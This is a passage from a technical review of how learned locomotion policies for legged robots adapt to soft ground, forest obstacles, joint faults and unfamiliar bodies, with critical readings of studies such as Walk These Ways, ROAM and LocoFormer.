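Soft surfaces differ in how well rigid training can stand in for them. An elastic one, such as a foam mat, acts like a second spring under the leg. Two springs in series have a combined stiffness $k$ given by

$$\frac1k=\frac1{k_{\text{leg}}}+\frac1{k_{\text{ground}}}$$

A leg of 6,000 N/m on a mat of 12,000 N/m is therefore equivalent to a leg of 4,000 N/m on a hard floor, the same stiffness as the weakened spring in the earlier illustration. A policy trained with weak motors, low joint gains or extra loads has already learned a suitable response to a leg that compresses too much.

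Sand doesn't spring back. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MILD*, model a foot that pushes a growing cone of compacted grains ahead of it as it sinks. The upward force depends on the depth and also on how fast the foot is moving, because the foot has to accelerate the grains in the cone. Moving the foot sideways meets a resistance of

$$F=k_D\,d\,h+b_D\,v$$

where $h$ is the depth, $d$ the length of the path the foot has travelled since it entered the ground, $v$ its speed, and $k_D$ and $b_D$ are constants of the material. On a rigid floor, friction has a limit that doesn't depend on the foot's path. In this model, the resistance grows as the foot ploughs on, and no friction coefficient reproduces that.

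Luo and colleagues argue that randomizing rigid terrain, or the springs and dampers of a standard contact model, can capture only part of how yielding ground behaves, and that policies trained this way perform considerably worse on real yielding ground. Their argument is strongest for the two-legged robots they study, because a large flat foot sinks unevenly, so the force varies across the sole and can tip the robot. They divide each footplate into small elements that sink independently, whereas earlier models for four-legged robots assume an even force over the whole contact area. The small feet of robots such as ANYmal and the A1 avoid much of this uneven loading, which may be one reason why training on rigid terrain worked so well for them.

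A robot trained on rigid ground may cross sand and still not walk as it should. In simulations for a lunar explorer, *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) found that the robot's gait changed and its average and peak torques rose when a granular contact model replaced the rigid one. A robot using a policy trained on hard ground may therefore reach its motors' limits sooner than its designers expect.

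Once a simulator models sinking, the ground's stiffness can have a training range. *GM-Loco* (2026) trains a humanoid on simulated granular ground with the teacher-student method Lee and colleagues used, and makes the true stiffness a privileged parameter. The policy changes its step frequency and the height of its swinging feet as the stiffness changes, and it has walked on basalt, dry sand and beach sand. For this robot, sand is interpolation as long as its stiffness is within the trained range. The result supports learned adaptation to sinking ground, but it does not show that a policy trained on rigid ground would adapt equally well.

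### Logs and vines in a forest

Videos of successful walks give little idea of how often natural ground stops a robot. To collect failures, Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026), in *ForEnt*, drove a Unitree Go2 through about 1.7 km of woodland at eight sites in Southampton. They recorded 69 entrapments, in which the robot could not keep moving forward without help, or roughly one every 25 m.

The first seven of the eleven recordings contain 57 entrapments. In 29 of these, a leg struck a rigid obstacle, typically the edge of a fallen log. Vegetation caught a leg in 16, the body came to rest on a log or branch in 8, and the feet sank into soft soil in 4. The leg strikes and the cases where the body rested on wood make up about two thirds of the entrapments, and both involve rigid obstacles, which an ordinary simulator can represent. Covering logs better in training might have prevented more entrapments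 than modelling mud.

The rate is weak evidence about forests in general, because Kirdwichai and Tarapore designed the dataset to concentrate failures. It also doesn't contradict ANYmal's record, because the Go2 is smaller and lighter and has less ground clearance. The Go2 also walked with a fixed trot at two steps a second, which the researchers chose to exclude the effects of gait adaptation. A robot with an adaptive policy might have freed itself more often.

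Vines would still be hard for a policy like ANYmal's. A foot caught on the edge of a step comes free when it rises higher, and practice on steps teaches that response. But a vine around the knee can follow the leg up and pull tighter. In one example, the operator freed the Go2 by reversing it. Learning to follow a forward command does not teach a policy to back up, so there would be a response gap even if the adaptation module correctly detected that something was holding the leg.

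### A person chooses the gait

An operator can supply the missing response if the policy offers more than one way of walking. In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) trained a single policy for the Unitree Go1 entirely on flat ground. Ordinary training settles on one of the many ways to cross flat ground. Margolis and Agrawal instead gave the policy eight adjustable inputs, including the timing between the feet, step frequency, body height, stance width and foot swing height, and rewarded it for following them.

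With a person adjusting these settings, the real robot climbed stairs and kerbs, pushed through thick bushes and crawled under a bar 22 cm above the ground. Different tasks needed different settings. The robot could sprint on slippery ground with a high step frequency but not a low one, while stairs needed a low frequency and a high foot swing. A wider stance kept it upright against shoves that toppled it in the sprinting gait. Margolis and Agrawal report several hours of such tests but no success rates.

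The benefit was measured only in simulation, on randomly placed platforms up to 16 cm high. The table shows how long the robot stayed up, as a share of the maximum episode length, averaged over three trained copies.

| Gait | Flat ground | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Trotting | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Pacing | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Pronking (all four feet together) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Bounding | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Separate policy without gait settings | 1.00 | 0.83 |

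On flat ground, none of these gaits has a survival advantage over the others. On platforms, trotting recovers about 30% of what the policy without gait settings loses, while pronking and bounding are no better than that policy. Raising the feet higher also helped. Training on flat ground therefore produced behaviour that was useful on platforms, but gave no indication of which behaviour that would be. Margolis and Agrawal say that their system still needs a human pilot to choose it.

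The pilot can also see a staircase or an approaching kick and change the gait beforehand, which an adaptation module without vision can't do. The policy estimates the robot's body velocity and the ground friction from 0.6 seconds of history, but Margolis and Agrawal didn't measure how much these estimates help. Their results are therefore evidence that a policy with varied gaits works with a competent operator, but not that the robot adapts to new terrain by itself.

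Training on flat ground also covered some features of the new terrain. The foot-swing height was set as high as 25 cm, so the robot had often practised lifting its feet high enough to step onto a 16 cm platform. The simulator also shifted gravity by up to 1 m/s², and a horizontal shift of that size pulls on the robot much as a 5.8-degree slope does. Nothing in training resembled a foot striking the side of a platform, which may be why the robot still fell. Almost all the failures occurred while it was walking forwards, and Margolis and Agrawal suggest the orientation of the knees or the distribution of weight as possible causes.

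### Wider gaps and taller stairs

*Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2026) replaces the pilot with a second network. The first network learns to walk with 11 gaits on slopes, stairs, gaps, rough ground and blocks. The second picks a gait for the terrain ahead according to a chosen criterion, such as low power use.

Unlike ANYmal and RMA's A1, this robot perceives the terrain before touching it. Both networks receive a map of 187 ground heights around the body. The map is exact in simulation, but on the real robot another network estimates it from a depth camera. The study describes no module that infers friction, load or ground softness. Its tests on larger obstacles therefore measure how well a policy generalizes to new shapes in its map, not how well it adapts online to hidden conditions.

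| Obstacle | Largest in training | Largest in test | Excess | Where | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.55 m | 0.8 m | 45% | simulation | not reported |
| Gap | 0.55 m | 0.7 m | 27% | real robot | not reported |
| Stair height | 0.25 m | 0.4 m | 60% | simulation | not reported |
| Wall | 0.5 m | 0.55 m | 10% | simulation | not reported |

The evidence for the simulated results is a video, which shows that each crossing is possible but not how often the robot fails. Bellegarda and Ijspeert list these results as quantified success beyond the training difficulty, but they report obstacle sizes, not success rates. Within the training range, they ran 100 simulated robots for each combination of gait, terrain, difficulty and speed, and most gaits almost always succeeded on stairs and gaps. They could have used the same procedure to measure success rates on the larger stairs and gaps.

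On the real robot, the researchers still chose the gait for the widest gap themselves, commanding a bound and a gallop across it at 1 m/s. In separate runs, the second network switched to a bound or gallop by itself at obstacles and gaps, but the researchers don't report that any of those gaps exceeded the training range.

The stairs are less of an extrapolation than the 60% figure implies, because training also included blocks with height differences of up to 0.5 m. The robot had therefore already practised getting onto ledges higher than 0.4 m, even though its legs are only about 0.38 m long when fully extended. The new element was probably having several such ledges close together. The 0.55 m wall is likewise only slightly higher than the tallest block used in training.

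Gaps have no such substitute in training, because random pushes, bumps or slippery floors don't teach a robot how far it must jump, and no other trained terrain removes the ground altogether. The 0.7 and 0.8 m gaps are therefore the study's clearest extrapolation. A robot jumping at speed often clears more ground than it needs to, which may be part of the explanation. The Go1 in *Walk These Ways*, which wasn't trained on gaps, covered 60 cm in a forward leap, measured from its front feet at take-off to its hind feet at landing.

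The way the policy controls the legs may help too. It doesn't command the joints directly but sets a few quantities in a fixed formula for the path of each foot. While a foot is in the air, its height relative to the hip is

$$z=-h+g_c\sin\theta$$

where $h$ is the body height, $g_c$ the foot clearance and $\theta$ the phase of the step. When Bellegarda and Ijspeert overrode the clearance with 0.24 m, twice the training maximum, the formula still produced a sensible path, and the policy only had to keep the robot balanced. In this case, the designers had built in the correct extrapolation. A policy that outputs joint angles would have had to learn it.

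None of this extends to new contact physics, and Bellegarda and Ijspeert list deformable ground, mud, snow and water as terrains they have not addressed. Deep snow and concrete of the same shape produce the same height map. After the first step, the joints would move differently on the two surfaces, but the policy receives only its current measurements and previous action, so it lacks the longer history it could use to detect the difference.

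## Locked joints, disabled legs and altered feet

A robot can often keep walking under a heavy load or on a soft floor by pushing harder or lifting its feet higher. But no command will bend a locked knee, so the robot has to coordinate its other joints in a new way. Damage therefore tests the policy's response at least as much as the adaptation module's estimate.

A change to the robot's body is easier to leave out of training than most kinds of ground. A robot with twelve motorized joints can train with nine of them locked one at a time, and researchers can then test it with one of the other three locked. The table lists the main experiments, starting with changes included in training and ending with changes left out of it.

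| Robot | Change in the test | Related training |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | one leg's joints restricted, or a load added | restricted joints and added mass |
| Kyon (four legs, 68 kg) | one motor without power | any one motor without power |
| Unitree A1 | one joint locked | any one joint locked, for only one of two policies |
| Simulated four-legged "ant" | one leg disabled | other legs disabled |
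| Simulated Unitree Go1 | one of three joints frozen | the other nine joints frozen, one at a time |
| Small six-legged robot | one leg removed | three floor surfaces, no damage |
| Real Unitree Go1 | roller skates on the front feet | normal walking, and one frozen joint per leg |

### A restricted leg and a familiar load

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage design like RMA's. The base policy trains in a simulator that varies the Go2's joint limits and trunk mass, and it receives these values as part of a description of the robot's body. An adaptation module then learns to estimate them from the last 20 steps of motion, or 0.4 seconds. About 50 steps gave the most accurate estimates, but the researchers chose 20 to balance accuracy and efficiency.

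The tests on the real Go2 either used software to restrict all three joints of the front-right leg or added one or two 2.5 kg battery packs to the trunk. Each condition had ten trials, and the paper reports each result as a fraction of the best one observed. The table converts these fractions back to success rates and times before failure, using the best values the paper gives (80% success and 13 seconds before failure).

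| Condition | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation | Time before failure without adaptation | Time before failure with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg limited to 0.3 of its range | 20% | 80% | 5 s | 13 s |
| Leg limited to 0.1 of its range | 0% | 30% | 2 s | 4 s |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% | 6 s | 12 s |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% | 4 s | 10 s |

Over all four conditions, the robot succeeded in 23 of 40 trials with adaptation and 5 of 40 without it, a difference far too large to be chance. With the most restricted leg, which kept a tenth of its range, it succeeded in 3 of 10 trials with adaptation and none without it, which could be chance. The published heading scores, which are cosines, imply that the adaptive robot also veered about 75 degrees off course in that condition, and about 30 degrees with the milder restriction. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes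 stable walking with "a fully locked leg", a harsher restriction than either of these.

The 5 kg load lies well inside the trained range of −3 to +7 kg, but half the trials still failed. As with RMA on TRON 1, covering a condition in training didn't ensure success. Some of the failures may come from a strict rule that also counted a trial as failed if any joint moved faster than 15 radians per second. Li and colleagues give no success rate for an intact, unloaded robot, so it's unclear how often the policy fails without damage or a load.

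It is less certain that training included the restricted leg. The published training range for the joint-limit scale is 0 to 0.5, while the text defines the scale as a multiplier whose normal value is 1.0. If both are taken literally, training covered both leg tests, but its final range left out the intact robot. If the listed numbers are instead the fraction removed, the joints always kept at least half their range in training, and both tests were extrapolation. The literal reading fits better with the simulation tests, where Li and colleagues mention extrapolation only for mass. They also don't specify whether the simulator ever restricted one leg while leaving the other three free. If it didn't, the robot with one restricted leg was a new combination of values already used in training.

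The simulation tests varied the trunk mass continuously and went somewhat beyond the masses used in training, which the paper calls mild extrapolation. The adaptive policies performed close to an oracle policy across a wide range of masses and joint limits, so the estimation gap was small there. Having the module estimate the physical values instead of a latent made little difference, whereas in the RMA study the policy that did so performed much worse. The results appear only as curves, with no separate score for masses outside the training range.

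Li and colleagues report no oracle test on the real robot, although they set the joint limits themselves and knew the weight of the batteries. It is therefore unclear whether an estimation gap or a response gap caused the failures with 5 kg.

The no-adaptation baseline in these trials is at a serious disadvantage because it is the same base policy acting on a fixed, false description of the robot as an intact, unloaded Go2. A fairer comparison, made only in simulation, was a policy that turns recent motion directly into commands. It follows LocoFormer, a 2025 method that has a much longer memory and was also tested with a locked knee. This policy generally did worse than the adaptive ones. However, such policies typically need several seconds of history, and this one apparently received the same short window as the adaptation module.

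### The same adaptation with and without fault training

*Saving the Limping* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment, tested an adaptive policy on a fault it had never trained on. It compared two policies for the A1, both using an RMA-style latent of eight numbers estimated from the last second of motion. One policy trained only on intact robots. For the other, the simulator locked a random one of the twelve joints near its current position partway through each episode. Both policies adapt online, so the difference between them measures the effect of training with the fault.

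In simulation, Liu and colleagues locked a random joint and recorded how long each robot survived over the next 20 seconds, with 1,500 robots per terrain. On average, the fault-trained policy survived 56.5% of that time, compared with 44.7% for the policy trained without faults. The medians differ more, at about 12 seconds and 4 seconds. On terrain with discrete obstacles, fault training raised survival by only 5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues note that the small A1 has trouble stepping up and down even when intact.

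The difference was larger on the real A1. The table shows survival as a share of 20 seconds.

| Locked joint | Trained with faults | Trained without faults |
|---|---|---|
| Hip, locked in software | 100% | 100% |
| Thigh, locked in software | 100% | 20% |
| Calf, locked in software | 100% | 5% |
| Calf, locked with a 3D-printed bracket | 100% | 35% |

The robot without fault training lasted about one second when its calf joint was locked in software, even though its adaptation module was running. A locked hip did no harm with or without fault training, probably because the hip moves much less than the thigh and calf when the robot walks straight ahead. Surviving an untrained fault therefore doesn't prove adaptation if the robot hardly needed the joint. Liu and colleagues don't report how many runs these percentages are based on.

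They also locked several joints at once, which never happened in training, and report that the fault-trained robot still moved forward safely. This is the study's only test of that policy on a fault outside its training, and they don't say which joints they locked or give a success rate.

Estimating a fault may be harder to learn than estimating a load. Liu and colleagues trained the estimator and the policy together, gradually replacing the true latent with the estimated one so that the policy could learn to cope with imperfect estimates. When they instead trained the estimator in a separate second phase, as RMA does, with the same total number of simulated steps, the reward dropped considerably, most with locked joints. They expect longer training would improve the result.

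The experiment includes no policy that trained on faults without estimating a latent, so it can't show whether training on faults alone would be enough.

### A motor that loses power

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It studies a loss of motor power, which leaves the joint swinging freely. In each simulated episode, one of Kyon's twelve joints, chosen at random, loses power at a random moment, so training includes failures of every joint. The affected motor keeps a quarter of its torque at the start of training, and this gradually falls to zero as the policy improves.

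The policy estimates a latent from its three latest observations, which span a few hundredths of a second. A version with only the current observation earned less reward, and adding a single past observation produced most of the improvement. A dead motor may be detectable that quickly, because the joint stops following its commands. But two successive joint positions also let the policy work out joint speeds, which it doesn't receive directly. That would help an intact robot too, so not all of the improvement comes from detecting faults.

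The policy sets both the joint positions and how fast the robot steps. With a dead knee, the robot usually walked on three legs, with quicker timing while it stood on one leg and slower timing while it stood on two. A leg with a dead hip motor could still help with balance. Gravina and colleagues found knee faults the hardest to handle.

The new conditions in this study are in the terrain. In a second simulator, the damaged robot climbed stairs with steps 10 cm high and 70 cm deep, and crossed ramps of up to 13 degrees. Training included steps of 4, 8 and 12 cm, and its steepest stairs rose at an average of 8.5 degrees, compared with 8.1 for the new ones. The stairs were therefore a mild change, while the ramps were steeper and were a type of terrain not used in training. The evidence for each is a series of pictures, without success rates. The real Kyon kept walking on a flat floor after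 a rear knee lost power, but the study reports no success rate for this test either.

### Adjusting a model of the robot while it walks

Some researchers have deliberately withheld a fault, and they used a different kind of adaptation. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the robot a dynamics model, a network with weights $\theta$ that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A planner tries out possible actions in this model and chooses those with the best predicted outcome. Before each decision, the robot adjusts the model to its last $M$ steps:

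$$\theta' = \theta+\psi\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac1M\sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1}\log p_\theta(s_{m+1}\mid s_m,a_m)$$

The gradient points towards weights that would have predicted those steps better, and $\psi$ sets how far the weights move. Less than a second of data is normally far too little to retrain a neural network, so training uses a form of meta-learning to search for starting weights $\theta$ from which a small adjustment is enough. It adjusts the model to the first $M$ steps of a stretch of recorded motion, then scores the adjusted model on the next $K$.

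Unlike an RMA policy, the planner can find a way of moving that the robot has never practised, if the adjusted model correctly predicts that a leg no longer pushes. This could reduce the response gap if one small adjustment makes the model accurate enough.

In simulation, the four-legged ant trained with randomly chosen legs disabled, and HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, trained with randomly chosen joints disabled. The tests disabled a leg or joint that had never been disabled in training. *Robots that learn to adapt* (Nagabandi and Clavera, 2019) shows the ant losing such a leg partway through a run.

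The meta-learned model did better with the withheld faults than both a similar model that never adjusts and an ordinarily trained model that adjusts in the same way during the test. Adjusting to recent motion also reduced the meta-learned model's prediction errors on the withheld leg, which is direct evidence that the adaptation itself worked outside the training conditions.

All methods in these final tests had only 1.5 to 3 hours' worth of experience, so the poor results of a policy trained without a dynamics model are weak evidence against such policies. With about two days' worth of experience, a meta-learned policy without a dynamics model outperformed the new method on the ant.

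The real robot was a small six-legged machine trained on about 30 minutes of random movement each on carpet, styrofoam and turf. On those surfaces, adjusting the model made almost no difference. The penalty for straying from the intended path averaged 4.23 with adjustment and 4.24 without, across the twelve published results. When the researchers removed a leg, which had never happened in training, the robot stayed near its path with the meta-learned model and did clearly worse with both comparison models. The results were similar on a slope, with a load to pull, and with an error in the measured position.

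This result separates adaptation from robustness unusually clearly. The two models were equally good in familiar conditions, so the advantage with a missing leg can't come from starting with a better model.

The necessary correction was probably simple, though, because the robot has only two motors, each driving the three legs on one side. Whether it loses a leg or slides down a slope, it can only change the speed of each side. A four-legged robot with a locked knee, by contrast, has eleven other joints to coordinate.

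Nagabandi and Clavera say they cannot tell in advance which changes the method can handle. They also say the robot does no better the hundredth time it meets a change than the first, because the model returns to its original weights after every step. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) addresses this lack of lasting improvement with a method that recognizes when a situation changes. In a test where a simulated six-legged crawler alternated between intact and crippled legs every 500 steps, the method identified the crippled periods, though its training had already included random crippled joints.

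*Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments* (2021) extends the approach to motor failure and amputation on a simulated four-legged SpotMicro, and leaves tests on the real robot to future work. Liu and colleagues write that meta-learning work on the SpotMicro struggles with unseen faults, such as a locked joint on a different leg, so the success with the ant may not carry over to every four-legged robot.

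### Choosing among learned limps

A robot can also adapt by switching between complete behaviours. In *Adapt On-the-Go* (2023), Chen, Chada and colleagues present a method called ROAM, in which each behaviour has its own policy and its own value function $V_i(s)$, a prediction of the future reward from state $s$ if the robot uses behaviour $i$. At every step, the robot picks a behaviour at random with probability

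$$P(i\mid s)=\frac{\exp V_i(s)}{\sum_k \exp V_k(s)}$$

When the robot chooses between two behaviours whose values differ by 5 points, it picks the higher-valued one with 99% probability. The values in these experiments are in the hundreds or above, so the robot nearly always uses the behaviour with the highest value.

Value functions are neural networks too, and they can predict high rewards in states that a behaviour has never visited. ROAM therefore trains them further before deployment, with a combined loss:

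$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{Bellman}}+\beta\,L_{\text{cross-entropy}}$$

The Bellman term keeps the values consistent with the recorded rewards. The cross-entropy term raises a behaviour's value in states from its own recordings and lowers the values of the other behaviours there. In the frozen-joint experiment, this reduced the average value in unfamiliar states from 746 to 543 and left the average in familiar states at 779.

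Chen and colleagues prove, for an idealized case, that with a large enough $\beta$, a behaviour with little or no training on a state gets no higher value there than one trained on it extensively. The proof doesn't cover states on which every behaviour has little or no training, which a new fault can easily produce.

During deployment, the robot also updates the policy and value function of the behaviour it is using. It gets one attempt at the task and is never reset to the start.

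One test of ROAM used a simulated Go1 that had learned nine limps, each with a different joint frozen. The robot had to walk 10 m with one of its other three joints frozen, and the frozen joint was chosen again every 100 steps. In another test, the robot had learned four behaviours, each with one slippery foot, and then had to walk with even lower friction under one or two feet. The table gives the average number of steps taken to finish, up to a maximum of 10,000.

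| Method | Withheld frozen joints | More slippery feet |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, updated during the run | 3,797 | 8,089 |
| ROAM, selection only | 1,565 | 1,268 |
| ROAM, selection and updates | 1,199 | 1,018 |

Choosing a suitable behaviour accounts for 86% of ROAM's advantage over the single policy when joints are frozen and 96% when the feet are slippery. Updating the weights adds much less. ROAM also took less than half as many steps on average as the other comparison methods: RMA, a classifier that picks a behaviour by recognizing which recording the current state resembles, and ROAM without the cross-entropy term. The result depends on $\beta$, however. With slippery feet, ROAM needed 772 steps at $\beta=0.5$ but 7,610 at $\beta=0.01$.

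This version of RMA struggled in particular when the frozen joint was one of the three withheld from training. The test directly measures how RMA handles faults outside its training, but the setup was unfavourable. RMA had unlimited practice with the other nine joints frozen, but nine fixed conditions are very few for a method that originally trained on millions of random combinations. An RMA policy trained on more varied faults might generalize well to the withheld joints.

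ROAM succeeded largely by actively searching for the trained condition that best matched the new fault. The limping gait it chose had often been learned with a neighbouring joint of the same leg frozen, or with the same joint of an adjacent leg frozen. Training again covered the new fault indirectly, through similar ones.

### Roller skates on the front feet

The real Go1 learned five behaviours without a simulator. It practised normal walking for 18,000 control steps, about 15 minutes at 20 commands a second, and then spent 3,000 more steps on each of four limps, with a joint frozen in a different leg each time. Chen and colleagues then fitted roller skates to its front feet. In two other tasks, the robot dragged a box tied to a back leg. The table shows the average time to finish and number of falls or readjustments over three trials.

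| Task | Normal walking only | Classifier | ROAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of 6.2 kg | 45.3 s, 2.3 falls | 42.7 s, 3 falls | 25.7 s, 0.7 falls |
| Box changing between 2.4 and 4.2 kg | 32 s, 1 fall | 28.3 s, 1.3 falls | 24.3 s, 0.3 falls |
| Roller skates | did not finish | 62.3 s, 2.7 falls | 27.3 s, 1 fall |

Rolling feet are a clear case of extrapolation because the robot never trained with them. The front legs had to slide while the back legs pushed, and some of the limps already relied heavily on the back legs. When the box was tied to a leg, ROAM often chose the limp for that leg, so the robot pulled mainly with the other three.

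The classifier had the same five behaviours as ROAM, which helps separate the effect of having the limps from the effect of ROAM's method. The robot could finish on skates with the limps available, although slowly and with several falls, but not with normal walking alone. ROAM took less than half as long as the classifier. Better selection probably explains most of that improvement, given the simulation results, but the researchers report no hardware run without weight updates. They also didn't run RMA on the real robot, and three trials per method leave the size of ROAM's advantage uncertain.

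Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some situations may be too different from anything in the robot's repertoire. If none of the stored behaviours moves the robot forward, choosing among them more accurately won't help. The robot would have to learn a new behaviour, as the two-legged TRON 1 did from 30 minutes of recorded motion.

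## Doubled ranges and unfamiliar bodies with a longer memory

ROAM can only choose among behaviours that the robot has already learned, and RMA's module infers everything from half a second of motion. LocoFormer, a policy from the robotics company Skild AI, has far more varied training and a much longer memory, which can include the robot's own recent falls. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained it on about 100,000 computer-generated robots, and it then controlled robots it had never trained on, including one with its lower legs cut off. LocoFormer is the strongest recent case for broad adaptation, although most of the demonstrations on real robots lack success rates.

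### Several attempts with the same robot

In most locomotion training, a fall ends the episode, and the policy starts the next one with an empty memory. A LocoFormer episode contains several trials with the same robot. When the robot falls, the simulator starts a new trial, and the policy keeps its record of the previous ones. Training maximizes the reward summed over all $k$ trials:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t}\gamma^{\,t+H_{i-1}}\,r_{i,t}\right]$$

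Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of trial $i$, $H_{i-1}$ is the number of steps in all earlier trials, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A policy that falls once and then uses information from the fall to walk earns much more than one that falls every two seconds, so training favours policies that use earlier trials.

The incentive to experiment early for the sake of later trials depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. At 0.99 per step, a reward five seconds away counts 8% as much as an immediate one, while at 0.998 it counts 61% as much.

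The simulator draws a time budget at random, gives the robot as many trials as fit within it, and then runs a final trial. Training starts with short budgets and short trials and lengthens both later.

LocoFormer uses one network to turn the history directly into joint commands. RMA's adaptation module is trained to reproduce a latent, whereas LocoFormer learns what to extract from the history through reinforcement learning alone. As in RMA, the weights stay fixed at deployment.

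### How the memory reaches back 18 seconds

LocoFormer is a transformer, a type of network that computes each output by weighing every earlier item in its input. The cost of doing so grows with the square of the input's length, which is a problem for a policy that adds 50 items a second. Liu and colleagues therefore use a variant called Transformer-XL, which divides the history into segments of 128 steps. While processing one segment, each layer also uses the stored results of the layer below for the previous segment. Those results already contain information from the segment before that, so each additional layer extends the memory by one segment. With six layers, the maximum is

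$$(6+1)\times128=896\ \text{steps},$$

or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second. That is 36 times as long as the memory of RMA's module and nine times as long as ANYmal's.

The 18 seconds are an upper limit. On the robot, the policy can directly access only the last 255 steps, or 5.1 seconds, and older information reaches it only through the stored results. Training doesn't adjust those results to help later segments, which saves computation but may make the oldest information less useful.

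### Ten robots withheld from training

The generated robots are two-legged, four-legged, or wheeled versions of either. The generator follows common design principles but copies no commercial robot. It varies the joints and their order, along with masses, centres of mass, control gains and joint limits.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not used in training. Each robot crossed rough terrain towards a random goal in 1,000 environments with "intensified" randomization, and its score is its average progress towards the goal, from 0 to 1. The table below averages the published scores by group and also lists TRON 1, the two-legged robot with pointed feet, separately.

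| Robots | LocoFormer at once | After 5 s of adaptation | Recurrent network | Short memory, kinematics given | Trained on that robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five bipeds (G1, H1, GR1, TRON 1, Berkeley Humanoid) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Three quadrupeds (A1, Spot, ANYmal C) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Two wheeled robots (TRON1-W, Go2-W) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
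| All ten | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| TRON 1 alone | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

LocoFormer initially scores within 0.03 of the policies trained on each robot, and five seconds of practice removes most of that difference. The "at once" score includes adaptation during the trial, because the memory begins to fill with the first step, so it does not measure how well the policy works without adaptation.

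Practice helped TRON 1 most, raising its score by 0.09, while the other robots gained between 0 and 0.04. Chance would produce a far smaller gain than 0.09 over 1,000 environments. In one published sequence, TRON 1 fell in its early trials but was walking by the fourth.

The difference of 0.59 from the recurrent network is weaker evidence about memory than its size suggests. That network, a GRU, compresses the whole history into one running summary, so it can also carry information across trials. Its low score may mean that it was hard to train on so many bodies.

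The fifth column is more informative because it shows a policy that received the robot's true kinematics (the layout and dimensions of its joints) but had a memory of only 64 steps (1.3 seconds). On G1, H1, A1 and Spot, this policy came within 0.04 of LocoFormer. TRON 1, its wheeled version and the Berkeley Humanoid account for 82% of the difference in the averages. A long memory therefore mattered a great deal for a few robots and little for several others. Even for those few, the difference may not be due entirely to memory, because the two policies also received different information about the robot's body.

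### A new robot and a new kind of robot

None of the ten robots appeared in training, but a new robot can still fall within the generated family. The A1, for example, has four legs with three joints each. If the generator produces legs both shorter and longer than the A1's and bodies both lighter and heavier, making the A1 walk is interpolation within the range that training covered. A new kind of robot would have a feature that the generator never produces, such as three legs.

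Two of the ten robots do have such features. The Berkeley Humanoid's hip joints are tilted in two places, while the generated bipeds' are tilted in at most one. Some of G1's joint axes are offset forwards or backwards, which the generator can't represent. LocoFormer immediately scored 0.98 and 0.96 on them, about the same as on H1 and GR1. This is extrapolation in body shape, though possibly mild, because a tilted hip changes where the foot lands for a given command, and so do many combinations of joint order and leg length that the generator produces.

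Without the generator's ranges, outsiders can't tell where the other eight robots lie relative to them. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* found that performance on unseen bodies improves with the number of bodies in training. This is consistent with the coverage explanation, since more bodies leave fewer gaps, but the same improvement would occur if the policy had learned a more general way of adapting.

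### Doubling the randomization

The test closest to extrapolation uses newly generated robots and doubles the randomization ranges. Liu and colleagues let each robot adapt for a set time, then measured how long it stayed up in a six-second run on rough terrain. They ran 50,000 episodes for each adaptation time. In all four groups, robots stayed up longer when they had more time to adapt.

The survival results appear only as curves. According to figures printed with a related plot, 15.4% more robots earned a reward above 6, and the reward at the 25th percentile rose by 3.6. The second increase means that robots doing badly at first benefited, but neither figure shows how often the robots fell before or after adapting.

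The paper also doesn't list the ranges it doubled. According to the appendix, training varied the standard parameters "over a much wider range" than an earlier study did. The descriptions of the test suggest, but don't state, that all the ranges doubled together. The randomized bodies still came from the same generator, so the test probably exceeds the training ranges more in physical quantities such as mass and gain than in body shape.

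Suppose each range becomes twice as wide around the same centre and the simulator draws values uniformly. Half the draws for each quantity then fall outside the training range. With six independent quantities, only roughly 1.6% of robots fall inside all six training ranges. If one end of each range is harder, about 82% of robots fall beyond the harder end for at least one quantity. In the main RMA test, only about a third of conditions were outside the training range in a plainly harder direction.

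As in the RMA test, widening some of the ranges would mostly make walking easier. Friction can't be negative, so a range of 0.2 to 1.2 can grow by only 0.2 at the slippery end but by 0.5 at the other. The published curves include these easier cases and don't show results separately for each quantity.

### What improvement over time adds

A single success rate combines the robustness a policy has from the start with what it gains by adapting. Separating the two usually requires a baseline that doesn't adapt, but the doubled-range test instead compares LocoFormer with and without five seconds of practice before the run. The weights and the family of robots are the same in both cases, so any improvement in survival after practice must come from the history in memory.

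This makes it better evidence for adaptation outside the training ranges than a high success rate on sand or under a heavy load. Only the curve over time would distinguish a policy that keeps 80% of robots upright by always using the same cautious gait from one that starts at 60% and improves to 80%.

The curve could reflect different kinds of adaptation. The policy might identify the robot's mass and motor strength and respond to them, or it might become more cautious after any fall. Giving one robot another robot's memory would help distinguish these possibilities. If the other robot's memory helped as much as the robot's own, the benefit would come from general caution.

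Liu and colleagues have some evidence for the more specific kind. They recorded the average output of LocoFormer's second layer for four humanoid variants over 4,096 runs. The outputs were similar in the first second and formed separate clusters by the fifth, so the memory comes to hold information about the particular body. But different bodies also move differently, which alone could separate the clusters, and the analysis doesn't show that the policy uses the difference to walk better.

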